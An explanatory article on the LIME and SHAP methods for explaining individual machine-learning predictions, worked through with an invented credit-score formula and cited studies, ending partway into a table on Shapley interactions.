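# LIME and SHAP: how they explain single predictions, what they assume, and when SHAP explains a whole model

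## What a local explanation of a prediction is

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Both give each property of the input a number, positive if the property pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed it down. LIME gets its numbers by fitting a simple model to the trained model's predictions for altered copies of the input. SHAP takes the gap between the prediction and an average prediction and splits that gap among the properties using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. People use both methods for models too large to read, such as neural networks or forests of a thousand decision trees.

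A model, for this purpose, is a function f. It takes an input x, which consists of values for a fixed list of features, and returns a number. The following credit score is invented, and small enough to work by hand:

f = 20 + 20A + 10B + 20AB

A is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, B is 1 if the applicant has low debt, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is a bonus of 20 points for having both. A third feature, C, is 1 if the applicant has a salary account and 0 otherwise. C does not appear in the formula, so it never changes the score, but in the lender's data C always equals A because everyone with a steady income has a salary account and nobody else does. A and B are independent and each is 1 half the time, so the four combinations of A and B are equally common in the data.

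| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Salary account (C) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |

The average score is 40. An applicant with A = B = C = 1 scores 70 and wants to know where the extra 30 points came from.

### Local, post-hoc, model-agnostic

Even in this formula, the value of low debt depends on whether the applicant has a steady income. It is worth 10 points to an applicant without one and 30 points to an applicant with one. In a linear model, one coefficient per feature describes that feature's effect for every input. Complex models have no such summary, but *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a short forerunner of the SHAP paper, points out that the relationships are easier to describe around a single prediction. A local explanation is an account of the prediction for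 one input, while a global explanation is an account of how the model behaves, or how well it predicts, over a whole population of inputs.

Local and global explanations can't replace each other. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, warns that a feature can matter globally but not locally, and the reverse. It also describes a bad model with high accuracy, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of a single post showed that the prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and the accuracy figure didn't reveal it because the held-out posts had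 the same quirk.

Both methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a model after training and leave it unchanged. In their general form they are also model-agnostic, meaning that they need the model's outputs on inputs the user chooses but no information about its internal structure. With this access, the user can change the inputs and observe how the output changes, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) describe in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. A user who could not see the credit formula could still discover that C has no effect by flipping C and getting the same score. However, this would require submitting an applicant with a steady income and no salary account, and the lender has never had such an applicant.

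Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that this approach lets a team replace its model without retraining the people who read the explanations, and compare two very different models in the same terms. The explanation can also use different features from the model. For example, a text classifier may compute with long vectors of numbers while its explanation lists words. The three also acknowledge limits. Where law or ethics requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable even if a good approximate explanation is available. A simple model may be the better choice if it is just as accurate. Local explanations of one flexible model can also seem inconsistent with each other, because the model may use a feature differently depending on the rest of the input, as the credit score does with low debt.

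### Additive attribution

LIME and SHAP produce explanations of the same form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it additive feature attribution and write it as

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is the amount that feature i adds when present. So g is a small linear model that approximates f near the input being explained. When every feature is present, g should equal f's prediction for that input. SHAP values meet this condition exactly, but LIME's fit may not.

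"Present" means the feature keeps the value it has in the input. The meaning of "absent" depends on the data. For text, LIME deletes the word. For images, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out a patch. A table of applicants has no equally obvious way to make a feature absent.

When the model is linear, the attribution is easy to find. Each feature contributes its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For the input x₁ = ½, x₂ = ⅓, the first feature contributes +1 and the second −1. These cancel, so the prediction equals the average prediction, 4. A prediction can therefore be average even when individual features have sizeable contributions.

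An additive attribution has no separate term for interactions. The credit score's bonus of 20 points belongs to income and low debt jointly, but the attribution has to assign it to φ_A, φ_B or both. Ribeiro and colleagues encountered this problem when they used LIME to explain why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." positive. LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". Only the two words together made the rating positive, so a reader who took each weight separately would conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

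SHAP is based on a value from game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It became a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, as Hart notes in *Shapley Value* (2008). Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used it to compare the importance of overlapping predictors in a regression model as a whole. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied it to single predictions. Earlier general methods masked one feature at a time, so they assigned no importance to either input of "1 OR 1", because either 1 is enough to produce the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of features, using random sampling to keep the computation feasible. Their 2013 paper covered both classification and regression, and included an experiment with 122 participants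 which suggested that such explanations improved people's understanding of a model. LIME, introduced in 2016, instead looks for a simple model that is faithful to f near one input. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, the Shapley-based methods and two techniques for neural networks all fit the additive form, and that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they thought desirable.

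### One output, on one scale

An attribution divides up a single number, so the user must first choose which number to explain. A classifier usually returns one probability per class. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also have the user pick a class first, and give the example of a model that predicts survival on the Titanic. The model gave one passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female accounted for the increase, while travelling third class and being an adult lowered her predicted chance. If the user had chosen "did not survive" instead, every contribution would have had the opposite sign.

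Even after the class is fixed, the explanation can depend on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) distinguishes three outputs of an ordinary logistic model: the probability p, the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), and the decision made by comparing either with a threshold. Suppose the lender accepts applicants who score 60 or more. Only applicants with both a steady income and low debt pass, so the two features play identical roles in the decision, and any even-handed rule must credit them equally. But steady income adds more points to the score than low debt does, so an explanation of the score would give it more credit.

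Many classifiers add up evidence in log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. Log-odds attributions can't be converted to percentage points feature by feature, because a feature's effect on the probability depends on the evidence already added. Suppose a model starts at log-odds 0, a probability of 50%, and two features each add 2. Either feature alone raises the probability to 88.1%, an increase of 38.1 percentage points. Together they raise it to 98.2%, an increase of 48.2 points, which is well short of twice 38.1. The log-odds attributions of 2 and 2 are still exact. A user can run SHAP on the probability directly, and the values will then add up to the difference in probability between the baseline and the prediction, but this is a new explanation and may rank the features differently.

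SHAP's documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives a deliberately extreme example. The model adds 1 to the log-odds when feature A is above 0, and 100 when feature B is above 1.5, which is rare. For an input where both are 0, the attributions in log-odds are −0.51 for A and −6 for B, but in probability they are −0.11 for A and −0.03 for B. The large jump that B could have caused shrinks to almost nothing in probability, which cannot rise above 1. In a less contrived setting, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found that the important features of the same model were ordered differently on the two scales.

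The difference between explaining a probability and explaining its log-odds matters most when the probability is near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a medical triage note containing two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so an attribution in probability would make that sign look negligible.

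Converting an average of log-odds to a probability does not give the average of the probabilities either. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. Their average is 2, but averaging the two probabilities and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. SHAP measures a prediction against an average, so its baseline also depends on the scale.

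*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining the log-odds, and treats the non-additivity of probabilities as an unavoidable limitation of additive explanations of classifiers. According to SHAP's documentation, the choice between log-odds and probabilities depends on the user's purpose. Going from 98% to 99.99% takes about thirteen times as much evidence, measured in log-odds, as going from 50% to 60%, so log-odds suit someone who cares about evidence. A patient or a borrower probably cares about the probability. Log-odds seem the better default for inspecting a model that internally adds up contributions on that scale, but the numbers mean little unless the scale is stated. The LIME paper explains probabilities, while SHAP's algorithm for tree models often reports log-odds, so their explanations of the same prediction can differ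 because of the scale alone, which is easy to overlook when comparing methods.

### Thirty points to divide

The credit score is already a single number in points, so the remaining task is to divide the 30 points between income and debt. Replacing one feature at a time overcounts them. Replacing the applicant's income status with that of a randomly chosen applicant lowers the expected score from 70 to 50, a loss of 20. Doing the same with debt lowers it from 70 to 55, a loss of 15. The losses sum to 35, five points too many, because losing either feature forfeits the bonus for having both, and part of that bonus is counted twice. Without the bonus in the formula, the losses would sum to 30.

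LIME and SHAP each have a way of dealing with the bonus, but both depend on choices that only the user can make, including whom to compare the applicant with. The gap is 30 points against the average of 40. It is also 30 points against an applicant with a steady income and high debt, who also scores 40, but then all of it must come from debt. Lenders face this choice in practice. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the US rule under which creditors give reasons for refusing credit, describe comparisons with applicants at or just above the passing score and also with all applicants. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, one declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The applicant's record and the model stayed the same, but the largest factor changed with the comparison group. It was delinquency when the group was a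 broad set of applicants who had narrowly passed, and revolving credit when the group was passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like the applicant's own.

The explanation also depends on what it means for a feature to be absent. The formula needs a value for A, so an "absent" income must be replaced with something, such as zero, the value of an applicant drawn at random, or a value that fits what is still known about this applicant. Under the last option, the salary account matters, because A can be worked out from C even when the income field is blank. The user then has to decide whether a feature that the formula never uses may earn some of the 30 points.

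The remaining choice is whether to ask about this applicant or about the model as a whole. A lender may want to know which features drive its scores in general, or which ones make the score a good predictor of default. One applicant's numbers are a poor guide to either. For example, steady income changes the score by 40 points for applicants with low debt, like this one, but by 20 points for everyone else.

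## Producing an explanation with LIME

The simple model that LIME fits around an input is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation. For an input x, the procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Rewrite x as a list x′ of parts that a person can recognise, such as words, with a 1 for each part.
2. Draw N altered lists z′ by setting some of the ones to 0.
3. Turn each z′ back into an input z that the model accepts, and record the output f(z).
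4. Give each z a weight that falls with its distance from x.
5. Choose at most K parts to appear in the explanation.
6. Fit a linear model in those K parts to the recorded outputs, by weighted least squares.

The time this takes depends on N and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, with N = 5,000. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took them about ten minutes.

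### The objective

The formula behind these steps is

ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), over all g in G

G is the family of simple models that the user is willing to read, and argmin picks the member g that makes the sum smallest. L measures the unfaithfulness of g, which is how much its outputs differ from those of f in the neighbourhood of x defined by the weighting πₓ. Ω(g) is the complexity of g. G could contain decision trees, with tree depth as Ω, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and measure complexity by the number of features with nonzero weights.

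For linear models they use a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from x. A copy at distance 0 has weight 1, and a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37. An error of 5 points on a copy of weight 1 adds as much to the loss as an error of 10 points on a copy of weight ¼. The model f takes z in its usual input format, while g takes only the ones and zeros of z′.

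Ω sets a hard limit on the number of features. It is 0 if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the choice with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients. When the penalty is high, every coefficient is zero, and as it falls, features enter the model one after another. LIME keeps the first K to enter and refits their weights by least squares without the penalty.

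According to the LIME documentation, the official package now selects features differently by default. For explanations of up to six features, it adds features one at a time, and for longer ones it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The Lasso is still an option. The final fit is a ridge regression, which pulls every coefficient slightly towards zero.

LIME assumes that a linear surrogate can approximate the model well enough near x. If the model is highly nonlinear even there, LIME still returns the best available g, which may fit poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the faithfulness of g on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The package returns R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which the user can compare with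 f(x).

### Altering text, images and tables

For text, z′ has one entry per word, and setting an entry to 0 deletes the word. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly choose how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then randomly choose which ones. This produces more copies that are close to the original than flipping a coin for each word would. With ten words, about one copy in ten lacks exactly one word, compared with about one in a hundred under coin flips.

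The weights in a text explanation are easy to test by deleting words and running the model again. A tutorial in the LIME repository explains a random forest's prediction that a newsgroup post was about atheism, which had a probability of 0.57. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so the surrogate predicted a probability of 0.31 without them. The forest's actual probability for the shortened post was close to 0.31.

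LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels, and greys some of them out. Ribeiro and colleagues show a picture containing an acoustic guitar, for which Inception's top three predictions were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The superpixels that counted most towards "electric guitar" lay on the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. By default, the package makes 1,000 altered images, compared with 5,000 altered rows for a table.

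LIME's second assumption is that the reason for the prediction can be expressed in terms of the chosen parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone belongs to the whole picture, so no set of superpixels can express it. Similarly, a list of present and absent words can't express word order. LIME still returns weights in these cases, and readers can't tell from the format that anything is wrong.

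For tables, the package by default cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. Suppose the cut points for income are 25,000, 40,000 and 60,000. An applicant who earns 45,000 has the feature "40,000 < income ≤ 60,000", and the explanation gives a weight to that condition. To make an altered row, the package picks a bin at random for each numerical column and draws a value inside the bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The entry in z′ is 1 if the value falls in the applicant's own bin and 0 otherwise. For a column of categories, the package draws each category as often as it occurs in the training data, and the entry is 1 if the category matches the applicant's.

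So an income counts as "present" if it falls in the same bin as this applicant's, whether it is 41,000 or 59,000. Two applicants who share every bin therefore get almost the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them very different scores.

The package samples each column separately, which assumes that features can change independently. They rarely do in real data, so the altered rows can include a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment. The repository lists better ways of sampling around a row as planned work, including conditional sampling, which would take the other columns into account. ELI5, a separate library with its own implementation of LIME, offers kernel density estimation instead, which draws new rows from a smoothed version of the data.

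The default rows are also less local than the method's name suggests. With quartile bins, each value in a sampled row has about a one in four chance of falling in the same bin as the applicant's. If the table has twelve numerical columns, a typical row changes nine of them. The chance that a row changes at most one is about 2 in a million, so 5,000 rows will almost certainly contain no such neighbour. The kernel can't correct this, because it only changes the weights of rows that have already been sampled.

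### The credit score by hand

The applicant who scores 70 has a steady income (A), low debt (B) and a salary account (C). All three features are already 0 or 1, so they don't need binning. An absent feature takes the value 0, and D² is the number of absent features. There are only eight masks, or patterns of present and absent features, so the fit can use all of them instead of a random sample. The table gives the weight of each mask, which is exp(−D²) for σ = 1. The *gaussian_kernel* function in the R package localModel computes its weights in the same way.

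| A | B | C | Score | D² | Weight at σ = 1 | Occurs in the lender's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 0 | 1.000 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 1 | 0.368 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.368 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.368 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 0.135 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 0.135 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.135 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 0.050 | yes |

A shortcut makes the fit easy. Each feature that is off multiplies the weight of a mask by exp(−1/σ²), regardless of the other features. After division by their total, the weights are therefore the probabilities of three independent coin flips, each of which leaves its feature on with probability

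p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²))

The score 20 + 20A + 10B + 20AB is already linear except for its last term, and the product AB splits up as

AB = pA + pB − p² + (A − p)(B − p)

The piece (A − p)(B − p) has a weighted average of zero and no weighted correlation with A, B or C, so a linear model can't reproduce any of it. Least squares keeps the rest, which gives coefficients of 20 + 20p for A, 10 + 20p for B and 0 for C, with an intercept of 20 − 20p².

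The coefficient of A is an average of the 20 points that steady income adds with high debt and the 40 it adds with low debt. The weight on the 40 is p, which depends only on the kernel width:

| Kernel width σ | p | Weight of A | Weight of B | Intercept | Surrogate's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| 1.3 | 0.64 | 32.9 | 22.9 | 11.7 | 67.5 |
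| 1 | 0.73 | 34.6 | 24.6 | 9.3 | 68.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The surrogate's score is 20(1 − p)² below the true score of 70. This gap is 5 points for a very wide kernel and shrinks to zero as the kernel narrows. With a very narrow kernel, LIME amounts to switching off one feature at a time. The resulting losses of 40 and 30 points each include the whole bonus, so the surrogate gives an applicant with none of the three features a score of 0 instead of 20.

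R² does not help a user choose a row of this table. It is 0.93 for the very wide kernel and 0.96 at σ = 1, and it approaches 1 as σ shrinks. A user would probably accept any of these fits, although the weight of A differs by a third between the extremes.

The explanation also depends on how many features it may contain. With K = 2, the Lasso drops C and nothing else changes. With K = 1, it keeps only A, whose weight is still 34.6 at σ = 1. The surrogate's score for the applicant falls to 61.9, however, because the explanation no longer includes the effect of low debt.

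Half of the masks, those with A = 0 and C = 1 or with A = 1 and C = 0, describe applicants who never occur in the lender's data. At σ = 1 these four masks carry 39% of the total weight. C gets a coefficient of exactly 0 because the fit includes them. In the other four masks A and C are always equal, so a fit to those alone could move any part of A's coefficient to C without changing any prediction. Including applicants who never occur does no harm here, since the formula gives them sensible scores. A model trained without any such applicants might return any score for them, and LIME would fit the surrogate to those scores just as it does to the rest.

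The package's default sampling would give nearly the same coefficients, with slight differences due to the random sample and the ridge penalty. Each column in the lender's data equals 1 in half the rows, so drawing the columns separately makes all eight masks equally likely.

### The tests of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses, so they needed models whose important features they already knew. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews and trained two readable classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Neither classifier used more than ten words for any review. Each explanation method then selected up to ten words for each of the 400 test reviews and was scored on recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that the explanation included. LIME's recall was above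 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

One alternative to LIME is a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

Recall measures whether the right words appear in the explanation, but it ignores their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues came closer to testing the weights in an experiment on trust with simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. It subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy features and judged the prediction untrustworthy if the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME led to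 better judgments than the three alternatives on both sets of reviews and for all four kinds of model tested. But the weights only had to be accurate enough to put the surrogate's prediction on the right side of a threshold.

In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and in the other two the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

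| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations highlighted the snowy superpixels, and nearly everyone drew the right conclusion. There was no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from seeing the same ten pictures and answering the same questions twice. Superpixels were also perfectly suited to showing this flaw. The result is good evidence that LIME can expose a gross error of this type to people trained to look for it. It provides little evidence about subtler errors, or about whether the size of a weight is reliable.

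### How large the weights should be

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, approached the question of size mathematically. They took a linear model, f = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b, for which everyone can agree on what the explanation ought to show. Their version of LIME for tables uses quartile bins and normally distributed columns and has no complexity penalty. It measures the distance between the actual values of two rows, where the package counts changed bins, and its kernel is exp(−distance²/2ν²), with ν as the width. As the number of altered rows grows, the weight of feature j settles at

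βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

When weighted, the values of feature j in the altered rows follow a normal curve centred between the feature's average and its value in the input. In the formula, αⱼ is the share of this curve that lies in the input's bin. θⱼ is the height of the curve at the bin's upper edge minus its height at the lower edge, multiplied by the curve's variance. βⱼ then simplifies to the slope aⱼ times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside.

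A feature that the model does not use has slope 0 and gets weight 0. In an experiment with ten features and the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, x₁ and x₂ received weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight features received zero, up to sampling noise. But x₁ and x₂ have equally steep slopes, and their weights differ almost threefold in size because the input is at a different position in each feature's range. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not read too much into the values of the weights.

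More worryingly, the weight of x₂ vanished when they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, although the model had not changed and x₂ mattered as much as before. The reading in terms of averages shows why. When the input lies in one of the middle bins, the altered rows outside the bin have values on both sides of it. At one particular width, their average equals that of the rows inside, so the weight is zero however steep the slope is.

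For example, take a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose quartiles are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, and an input with the value 0.5. With a wide kernel, the values outside the bin from 0 to 0.67 are lower on average than those inside, so the weight has the same sign as the slope. At ν ≈ 0.70 the weight is zero. With a narrower kernel, most of the outside values that still count are above 0.67, so the weight takes the opposite sign, and a feature that raises the score appears to lower it. The weight is correct in the sense that being in this bin does lower the score compared with those neighbours, but hardly any reader would interpret it that way.

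For a linear model, the package's distance doesn't behave quite like Garreau and von Luxburg's, which they regard as a smoothed version with the same behaviour. When distance is the number of changed bins, every value outside the bin is equally far away, so the kernel width cancels and can't make a feature disappear. The bin's position still matters a great deal. If the feature above has a slope of 1 and the altered rows follow its normal curve, the package's weight is about 1.7 for an input in the top quartile and 0.43 for an input in the quartile below. In the package, the kernel width matters when features interact, as income and debt do in the credit score.

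The same analysis shows that the surrogate's prediction usually differs from f(x), even when f is linear. A surrogate built on bins can only reproduce averages over a bin, and the input is rarely average for its bin. A gap between the two predictions therefore does not always mean that the model is nonlinear.

Later work extended these results to the other forms of LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives explicit limiting weights for the package's default procedure on tables. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) does this for text and shows that the weights are linear in the model, so the explanation of an average of several models is the average of their explanations. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the model is smooth, a superpixel's weight resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated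 gradients is a separate explanation method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

None of this work provides a rule for setting the width. Garreau and von Luxburg describe what happens when it is too large or too small. If the width is very large, the surrogate has to approximate f everywhere, which a linear model can't do when f is complicated. If it is very small, only rows with every feature present count, and the surrogate becomes a constant.

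The package's default kernel width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. (Garreau and von Luxburg give it as 0.75 times the number of columns, which for twelve columns would be 9 instead of 2.6.) If each feature is off half the time, a typical altered row has D² equal to half the number of features, so a fixed width would leave a large table with almost no usable rows. At σ = 1 and 30 features, the typical weight is about 3 in 10 million. With the default width, it is 0.41 for a table of any size. This keeps the fit stable, but the neighbourhood grows with the table. Widths can only be compared if the kernel formula is known, because a width of 1 with 2ν² in the denominator is the same as a width of 1.41 with σ².

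ELI5's documentation warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. This happens with the credit score if the bonus of 20 points for having both a steady income and low debt becomes a penalty of 30 points. The weight of steady income is then 20 − 30p, which is +0.7 at the package's default width for three columns, about 1.3, and −1.9 at a width of 1. Steady income raises the score of applicants with high debt and lowers it for those with low debt, and the width determines which effect dominates the average. A single number would mislead at any width, but a sign that flips between two reasonable widths suggests that the feature interacts with another.

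The choice of distance is another assumption. If distance is the number of changed features, a changed postcode counts as much as a changed income. Using the actual values instead requires a common scale for quantities such as years and euros. The textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* notes that a suitable distance can be hard to define when a table mixes numbers and categories, but still considers the distance the least arbitrary of the choices that define the neighbourhood.

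A user who wants a truly local explanation may also need many more altered copies. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of copies LIME needs for its weights to come close to their limiting values. The bound grows with exp(4/σ²), so halving the kernel width σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. Most explanations will need far fewer copies than this worst-case bound, but a narrower kernel still increases the number needed, because it gives nearly all the copies almost no weight and the fit depends on the few that remain.

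A user can avoid this with the coin flips from the credit example, by switching each feature off with probability 1 − p and giving all the copies equal weight. With enough copies, the coefficients are the same as when each feature is switched off half the time and distant copies are discounted. For the credit score at σ = 0.5, each altered applicant would keep each feature with a probability of 98%, so 5,000 runs would include about 90 in which steady income is off. The user still has to choose p, which determines how far from the applicant the explanation reaches.

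## Defining Shapley values for a prediction

SHAP needs a value function rather than a kernel width. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The set S is called a coalition, a term from game theory, where v(S) is what a group of players S can earn by working together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the earnings are the prediction.

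For the credit score, let an absent feature take its value from a randomly chosen applicant in the lender's data, regardless of which features are present, and let v(S) be the average score over all such draws. (Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with a different rule and then use this one as an approximation.) When no feature is present, v is the overall average score, 40. When only steady income is present, the randomly chosen applicant has low debt half the time, so v is the average of 40 and 70. When only low debt is present, v is the average of 30 and 70. The salary account (C) is not in the formula, so adding it to a coalition never changes v.

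| Coalition | v |
|---|---|
| No features, or C | 40 |
| A, or A and C | 55 |
| B, or B and C | 50 |
| A and B, or all three | 70 |

### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose we add the features one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in v. If income comes first, it raises v from 40 to 55 and gets 15 points, and debt then raises v to 70 and also gets 15. If debt comes first, it gets 10 points and income gets 20. The two orders divide the same 30 points differently, and nothing in the problem favours either one. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Income gets (15 + 20)/2 = 17.5 and debt gets (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5. The salary account gets 0 because adding it never changes v.

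With ten features there are 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 coalitions, so it saves work to group the orders by what matters, which is the set of features that arrive before feature i. For M features, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all coalitions S without i

The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, the features that come after i can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are M! orders in total. With three features, the weight is ⅓ for the empty coalition, ⅙ for each single feature and ⅓ for the pair. Income therefore gets

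φ_A = ⅓·15 + ⅙·20 + ⅙·15 + ⅓·20 = 17.5

where the four terms are for joining nobody, B, C, and both B and C.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the weight as 1/M divided by the number of coalitions of the same size. Every coalition size therefore has the same total weight, because a feature is equally likely to arrive in any position. With ten features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, and the 126 coalitions of four other features together have a weight of 1/10.

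The weights add up to 1, so a SHAP value is a weighted average. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that similar models have similar explanations. If two models' predictions differ by at most 1 point on every input, each feature's SHAP values for the same applicant differ by at most 2 points.

Lundberg and Lee's paper misstates this formula. Its sum runs over coalitions that include feature i but uses the weights for coalitions without it, so the weight of the full coalition contains the factorial of −1. For coalitions that include i, the weight should be (|S| − 1)!(M − |S|)!/M!. Van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a bachelor's thesis that works through Lundberg and Lee's two main theorems, gives the correct version.

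### Four axioms

Averaging over all orders sounds fair, but so do other rules. The main argument for this one is that no other rule has the following four properties, which game theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the features' values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, which is 30 here.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
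- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two, and multiplying v by a number multiplies every value by that number.

*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) discusses why each axiom is useful for explaining predictions. The benefit of linearity is perhaps the least obvious. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and linearity guarantees that the forest's explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Linearity also matters for models with several outputs, for which Biccari and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying the four axioms must explain each output separately.

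Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four. The idea of the proof is to build v from a constant and a set of bonuses, each of which is paid only when every member of some group is present. For the credit score,

v = 40 + 15 (if A is present) + 10 (if B is present) + 5 (if both are present)

C adds nothing to the last bonus, so it gets 0 of it by the dummy axiom. A and B are interchangeable in this bonus, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. By efficiency these amounts add up to 5, so each gets 2.5. The same reasoning gives the 15 to A and the 10 to B. By linearity, A gets 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 and B gets 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. The axioms determine each of these amounts. The same argument works for any number of features, because every value function breaks down into such bonuses, and each bonus is split equally within its group. The average over orders satisfies all four axioms, so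 it is the only rule that does.

### Where the interaction went

The formula adds 20 points for having both a steady income and low debt, but the joint bonus in v is 5 points. A quarter of all applicants get the 20 points, so the bonus contributes 5 points to the average score. Knowing only that the applicant has a steady income raises the expected bonus from 5 to 10, as does knowing only that they have low debt. Knowing both raises it to 20. So of the 15 points above the average, 5 come from income alone, 5 from debt alone, and 5 only from the two together. Dividing the last 5 equally gives each feature 7.5 points in total.

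| Term of the formula | In the average score | To income (A) | To debt (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
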